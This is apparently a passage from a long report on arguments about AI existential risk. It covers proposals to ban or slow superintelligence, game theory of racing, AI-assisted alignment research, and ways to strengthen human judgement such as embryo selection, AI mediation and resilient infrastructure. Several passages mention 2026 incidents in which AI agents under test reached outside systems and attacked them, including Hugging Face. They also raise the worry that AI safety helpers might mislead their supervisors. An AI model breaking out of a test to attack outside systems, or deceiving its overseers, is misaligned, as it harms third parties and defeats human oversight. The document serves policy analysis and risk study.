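### Ordinary failings

One reading of these events is that the danger comes from people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this view as the "Argument from Human Frailty". By frailty they mean limited knowledge, bias, carelessness and selfishness, in organisations as well as individuals, and in those who use or regulate AI as well as those who design it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

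1. AI can threaten human existence only in combination with human frailty.
2. Reducing the relevant frailties would therefore reduce the threat.
3. People have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks come from ordinary failings, but reject the conclusion. People can work on both these failings and the risk of takeover, and may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter. Swoboda and colleagues also warn that if every bad outcome counts as frailty because somebody could have prevented it, the first premise is true of all technology and gives no guidance. People may also be unable to reduce their failings enough, especially if they get only one chance.

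The July incidents support both sides of this dispute. Better-configured tests and closer monitoring would probably have prevented the break-ins, and companies should want those whatever they believe about superintelligence. But misconfiguration doesn't explain why agents that could reach outside systems went on to attack them. To find that out, researchers have to study the agents' training, which is a low priority under the frailty argument.

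Swoboda and colleagues add that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about AI risk that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong. The pessimists' estimates should still count, because someone who gives equal weight to estimates of 1 per cent and 50 per cent should act as if the risk were about 25 per cent. But the pessimists should also be wary of their own certainty. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively, which is a very confident judgement about something that has never happened.

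### A ban, a long delay or a slower pace

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, make the most drastic proposal, a worldwide treaty against building superintelligence. The treaty, as quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), would forbid work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The reason for the ban is a cognitive limit, since nobody knows how much further progress would produce a superintelligence, and people should therefore stop well short of that point.

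MIRI wants governments to begin by building an "off switch". They would track advanced chips, confine advanced AI work to monitored sites and agree in advance who could order a shutdown. MIRI thinks making superintelligence safe could take several generations of researchers, and some of its members hope that people with enhanced intelligence could do it sooner. MIRI doubts that a well-funded crash programme would work, because someone would have to identify the few experts able to recognise a fatal flaw, from among many people with strong reasons to believe in their own proposals.

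In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the group wants the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each can verify. Several companies in several countries would then develop AI slowly and openly, publishing everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, said this would let outsiders check the companies' work. The group admits that governments may well ignore the proposal.

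Amodei's proposal of September 2026 is the mildest. He made it because of the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI, which he fears could advance faster than people can control it. He wants evaluators inside every AI company, then agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, then coordination with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He says that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

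In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but still rejected a full pause as neither possible nor desirable.

The proposals differ partly because their authors disagree about how fast safety research works. The launch model from the case for hurrying can show how much this matters. Suppose a launch today would have a 20 per cent chance of disaster:

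| Extra time | Risk if it falls 2% a year | Risk if it falls 10% a year | Risk if it halves every 2.9 months | Chance of another catastrophe meanwhile, at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 20.0% | 19.8% | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 years | 19% | 16% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| 14 years (to 2040) | 15% | 5% | Almost none | 1.4% |
| 60 years | 6% | 0.04% | Almost none | 5.8% |

Amodei's extra year or two would be enough if the rate were close to the one in the fourth column, which comes from Gan's scenario. At 10 per cent a year, the AI Futures Project's date looks much better, and at 2 per cent even 2040 is too early. Nobody has measured the true rate, so anyone choosing among these plans has to guess it.

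An older estimate also favours a long wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, written in 2022, put the risk of an immediate launch at 50 per cent and assumed that each year of research would remove about one percentage point. A year's exposure to nuclear war, asteroids and other existing dangers adds far less risk than that research would remove. The paper's strongest reason to hurry is the danger from other new technologies, especially engineered viruses. But Toby Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30 per century, so a year's delay would add only about 0.03 percentage points. The author called the inputs very uncertain.

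### Delay also depends on fallible people

Anyone who distrusts human judgement should also distrust the people who would manage a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and announced its six-week delay eleven days later. Amodei himself says voluntary measures are not enough. Mandatory risk reports may not be enough either, since thezvi doubts anyone could write rules for them that a reluctant company couldn't easily game.

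Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If institutions are that slow, faster AI progress leaves them further behind, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample. They may also be slow to lift a ban that is no longer needed.

Delaying is still easier for people than launching safely. Inspectors who miss an illegal data centre one year can change their methods and find it the next, as long as that one data centre was not enough to build a superintelligence, so they get the feedback and repeated practice that skill depends on. The two possible errors also differ in the harm they could do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists the harms for the proposed treaty. A country that signs unnecessarily may lose economic,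 medical and military benefits, and may fall behind countries that cheat. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, everyone may die. However, this comparison assumes the book's account of the danger is right, and the years of life that people lose to delayed cures cannot be restored.

### Rivals who may not stop

Any country or company that slows down alone may fall behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that whoever wins at AI wins. The *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. Elon Musk endorsed the idea, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected research to continue while companies withheld some of the results. Withholding a release would not have prevented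 the July attack, because the attack happened during a test.

Whether rivals race depends on how dangerous they think racing is. In the example of two states developing a weapon, racing paid because the chance of an accident was only 20 per cent if one state raced. Call that chance *a*, and let it double if both race. The results for one state are then:

| | If the other takes care | If the other races |
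|---|---|---|
| Take care | 50 | −100*a* |
| Race | 100 − 200*a* | 50 − 300*a* |

Racing is better in both columns when *a* is below 25 per cent, and worse in both when it is above. Two states that believed *a* was above 25 per cent would slow down without a treaty or mutual trust. MIRI believes something like this because it thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone, including whoever built it, but most governments evidently don't. Agreement between rivals may therefore depend less on diplomacy than on evidence about the danger, such as public reports of incidents. Amodei's November essay welcomed a new hotline on which the United States and China can report incidents to each other.

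Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might get ahead. As thezvi points out, this leaves open whether he would support a pause that included them.

### Machines as safety researchers

The last reply is that people won't have to do the safety work alone. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher, saying that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It broke up the team ten months later, after many of its members had resigned.

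*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), one of the team's experiments, tested a small version of the problem by training GPT-4 on the often mistaken answers of a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. With some extra techniques, GPT-4 performed nearly as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor. So a weak supervisor can sometimes bring out abilities it doesn't have. But the method worked much less well for judging a chatbot's answers, which is closer to what people would need from it. GPT-4 also had no reason to mislead its supervisor, whereas MIRI objects to using AI for alignment because the helpers may themselves be misaligned.

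Machines could produce ideas much faster than people could check them. Suppose they propose 1,000 safety methods, of which ten work, and reviewers judge each one correctly 95 per cent of the time. The reviewers will accept nine or ten good methods and about 50 bad ones, so about five in six accepted methods will be unsound. A second, independent review would reduce that to about one in five. Doctors can misjudge positive tests for rare diseases for the same reason.

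Better checking tools would change these numbers. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, found with help from a research version of Claude. The communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, said they had verified it. A reader who could never have found the proof can therefore trust it. AI can speed up the parts of safety research that people can check in this way, such as proving that software has no flaw of a certain kind. But nobody has yet defined safety for a superintelligence in a form that a program could check.

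## Ways to improve human judgement before superintelligence

People who think human minds are too limited have options besides rushing to build superintelligence or waiting for it. Engelbart wanted better tools to make people more effective. Later writers have proposed having more intelligent children, using AI to mediate political arguments, and building power grids that staff can restart by hand. Some of these proposals would take decades, and superintelligence may arrive sooner.

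### Selecting embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence, and the parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over picking at random is

gain = *i*(*n*) × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs, and *i*(*n*) is how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos lies above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain by only about 60 per cent.

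Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014) gives the best-known estimate of how much embryo selection could raise IQ. It assumes that predicted IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which would require a genetic score that captures nearly all the inherited differences between siblings. Selecting the best of ten embryos would then gain 11.5 points. Interweave Consulting's blog post about the paper, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. Nobody had such a score in 2014, and Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

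Companies now sell embryo selection for intelligence. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that in September Nucleus Genomics, a New York start-up, claimed a gain of about 7 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani and colleagues, 2019) had estimated the gain at about 3. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical blog post, calculates that even the best possible polygenic score of the usual kind would give only about 6.

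| Assumption | Gain from five embryos | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect score (2014 estimate) | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Nucleus's claim (2026) | About 5 | About 7 |
| Ceiling from studies of siblings | 4.5 | 6 |
| Scores available in 2019 | 2.5 | 3 |

Nucleus's figure is above the sceptic's ceiling, probably in part because the company corrects for the unreliability of the short test it uses. A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the most intelligent embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already advised doctors not to use such screening for now.

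Real gains are also smaller than the table suggests, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that these losses and the limited supply of eggs would cut a theoretical gain of 3 points to less than 0.7. Many couples get only two or three viable embryos (Exame, *QI antes do nascimento?*, 2026). Britain, Germany and France ban the practice (Live Science, 2026).

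Even on the company's figures, the effect on society would be small. IVF accounts for about 2.8 per cent of American births, or roughly 100,000 babies a year. If all of them gained 5 IQ points, about 380 would score above 145, compared with 135 otherwise. About 4,900 children in that range are born in the country each year anyway, so the total would rise by about 5 per cent. Schooling can do as much for an individual. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education added between 1 and 5 points.

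Much larger gains would need iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and choose again, fitting several generations into a few years. If every round added 11.5 IQ points, five rounds would add nearly 60, though later rounds would probably add less.

The main obstacle, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese scientists had made working mouse eggs this way by 2016. In 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University used another method to make human eggs from skin cells, then fertilised them. Only about 9 per cent of the embryos reached the stage at which clinics usually transfer them, and these had abnormal chromosomes. The researchers expected to need at least another decade before they could ask for a clinical trial.

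### Enhanced people as safety researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely feels right. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare these researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell that they were wrong about turning lead into gold. They want there to be people a step or two smarter than Einstein, who might notice when they were rationalising. Such people would also have ordinary human motives, which nobody knows how to give a machine.

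Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the plan may not work and that the enhanced group might try to seize power. A more basic doubt is whether greater intelligence makes people less overconfident. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) found that students with higher college entrance test scores were just as prone to several biases, including anchoring and favouring their own side. But no study of students can show how people far above the present human range of intelligence would think.

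tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, offers a shorter argument for enhancement. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. The first step is doubtful if the main danger is something only very clever people can build. MIRI's *New Paper* conceded this when it discussed Shulman and Bostrom's work. A more intelligent humanity might be wiser about AI, but building AI is easier to divide among many workers than making it safe, so extra talent might speed up the dangerous part more.

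### More ability, the same motives

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raise a more general objection in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008). They argue that it is easier to harm people than to help them. One person with a car can kill several people in a minute but will rarely get the chance to save as many. As knowledge spreads, more people become able to kill on a vast scale, and it takes only one who is willing to do so.

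Suppose 100,000 people could make a deadly virus, and one person in a million would release it. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 would do so is about 10 per cent. If 10 million people could make the virus, about ten of them would release it, and the willing share would have to fall a hundredfold to bring the risk back to 10 per cent. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into moral enhancement, meaning ways to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, with drugs or genetic changes if these prove safe and effective.

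John Harris, a British philosopher who favours cognitive enhancement, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He argued that a person who cannot choose wrongly deserves no credit for choosing well. He also thought that much wrongdoing rests on false beliefs, such as a racist's beliefs about other people, which education can correct. A drug that dulls unjustified hostility would also dull the hostility a murderer deserves. Finally, he argued that delaying cognitive enhancement until morality caught up would also delay the science people need against disease and other threats.

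Persson and Savulescu answered that kind people are no less free than cruel ones, and that preventing mass murder might be worth some loss of freedom anyway.

Some experiments support Harris. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Groups with higher scores on a reasoning test learned to cooperate far more than the others. The evidence for moral drugs has weakened. Oxytocin, a hormone that had seemed to make people more trusting, had no overall effect on trust when Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated the original experiment with 677 people.

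But cooperation among ordinary players doesn't address the worry about one person in a million. Moral enhancement doesn't address it well either, because that person would be among the last to volunteer for treatment. The argument better supports controls on dangerous materials and instructions. It applies only weakly to embryo selection, which would produce few extra experts, but an AI system that could teach virology to anyone who asked might spread expertise much faster.

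### Tools for thinking together

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a mediator called the Habermas machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small British groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several joint statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the machine revised it.

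Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. But the machine didn't check facts, so a group that shared a mistaken belief could agree on it more easily.

Later work raises doubts about how well this would transfer to real politics. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Whoever controls an AI mediator could therefore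 use it to steer a group.

Fact-checking has had larger measured effects, though not always good ones. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's verdicts on news headlines. The model identified most of the false headlines, but its verdicts didn't improve people's judgement overall. People believed true headlines less when the model labelled them false.

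The timing of a correction also matters. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied the corrections that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. Reposts fell by about 46 per cent after a correction appeared, but by only about 12 per cent over a post's whole life, because most of the sharing happened before the correction.

AI can advise human forecasters as well as compete with them. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave some of 991 forecasters a model with instructions based on the habits of superforecasters. Their accuracy improved by roughly a quarter compared with people who had a weaker model that offered no forecasts. A model made to be overconfident and ignore base rates helped others about as much. People may have gained more from arguing with a model than from its advice.

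Michelucci (2016), in *Human Computation and Convergence*, thought that problems such as climate change and war had become too complex for individuals to solve, and that superintelligent machines might come too late to help. He proposed "human computation", in which people do the parts of a calculation that machines do badly. In Stardust@home, 30,000 volunteers searched microscope images for comet and interstellar dust, and the project found seven particles that probably came from outside the solar system. Players of Foldit, a game about folding proteins, produced a few solutions better than any computer's.

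These projects worked because someone could check the answers, which is harder with a plan to prevent a war. Machines can also now do some of the work that people did. Since 2020, AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, has predicted the shapes of most known proteins without any players. Human computation is therefore most useful where people still have information that machines lack, such as what they want or what is happening in their own town.

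### Building the defence first

Better judgement matters less if people develop protections before the dangers they guard against. In 2002, Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development.

Suppose a cheap way to make a pandemic virus arrives in 2030 and a good defence in 2040, with a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year in between. The total risk is about 5 per cent. Getting the defence five years earlier would halve that risk, as would delaying the method of making the virus by five years. Bringing both forward by five years would leave the risk unchanged.

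One possible defence is far-UVC light, a form of ultraviolet that kills airborne microbes and appears to be much safer for skin and eyes than ordinary germicidal lamps. Eadie and colleagues (2022) installed it in a room-sized chamber and kept spraying in bacteria. Within minutes, the light had reduced the number in the air by about 98 per cent. Researchers still have to show how many infections the lamps would prevent in schools and offices. A government could both pay for lamp trials and restrict dangerous research on making viruses spread more easily through the air, without having to know which virus will come next.

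Beneficial research is often hard to separate from dangerous research. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) described software that their company used to steer new medicines away from toxic molecules. When they reversed one setting so that the software sought toxicity, it proposed 40,000 molecules within six hours, including the nerve agent VX. Restricting work on transmissible viruses may also deprive scientists of knowledge that would help them design vaccines.

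AI safety research has the same problem. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, but it also helped turn language models into products that companies raced to improve. According to the argument from cognitive limits, people lack the foresight to judge whether an invention will mainly protect them. The approach is therefore strongest for inventions like the lamp, which would be hard to turn into a weapon.

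### Systems that need less judgement

The simplest option is to build systems that ordinary people can run safely. Spare parts, food stocks, staged software releases and manual switches make people's mistakes less harmful or give them more time to respond.

In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. According to Lee, Assante and Conway's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the power companies restored power within several hours by sending staff to close the switches at substations by hand. The control software stayed damaged for much longer. A more automated grid with nobody trained to operate the switches by hand might have taken longer to recover.

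Safety of this kind costs money every year, including the years when nothing goes wrong. After the 2025 blackout, Spain's grid operator kept more gas plants running to control the voltage, and customers paid for them. Food reserves are harder to build up. The world's grain stocks would last about four months. Another year's supply would be nearly 3 billion tonnes, which at $250 a tonne would cost over $700 billion, not including storage. Buying it quickly would also raise prices for people who already struggle to afford food.

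Looser coupling has other drawbacks. Staged releases leave most customers unprotected for longer when an update blocks a new attack. Regions that disconnect from each other can't easily help each other the way France and Morocco helped Spain. Manual fallbacks work only if staff practise them, as Bainbridge warned. A company that pays for all this may lose business to one that doesn't, so governments usually have to require it of every company.

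Simplification does little against an engineered virus or a hostile superintelligence, although stockpiles and local production would help survivors. Its advantage is that people can test it. For example, an operator can switch off the automatic controls and see whether the staff can manage without them.

### Lead times

The dates for protective lamps, reserves and fallbacks below are rough guesses, since they depend mostly on what governments choose to spend.

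| Option | When people could start | When it would have much effect |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting embryos | Now | 2050s, once the children are adults |
| Iterated embryo selection | Late 2030s at the earliest | 2060s or later |
| Moral enhancement | No proven method | Unknown |
| AI mediation, fact-checking and decision support | Now | Within a few years, if institutions adopt them |
| Far-UVC lamps | Now, in trials | 5 to 15 years |
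| Staged releases and emergency drills | Now | Months |
| Larger reserves and manual controls | Now | 2 to 20 years |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within ten years. Other forecasts are slower. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave machines a 10 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A child born from an embryo chosen today would be about nine in ten years and about twenty in 2047.

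Enhanced researchers are therefore an option only for people who already support a very long delay. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts this, saying that the plan would need years or decades of work by many such researchers and could not run alongside a race to build AI. Bostrom, who counts only people now alive, usually arrives at delays of less than ten years, which would end before the enhanced children finished primary school. The 30-year wait in the simpler model of extinction would be just long enough for them to start work.

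The quicker options would help on any of these timetables, and they also affect how long it is worth waiting. If reserves and better defences halved the other dangers in that model, the best wait would increase from 30 to 37 years, and the chance of reaching safety would rise from 96 to about 98 per cent.
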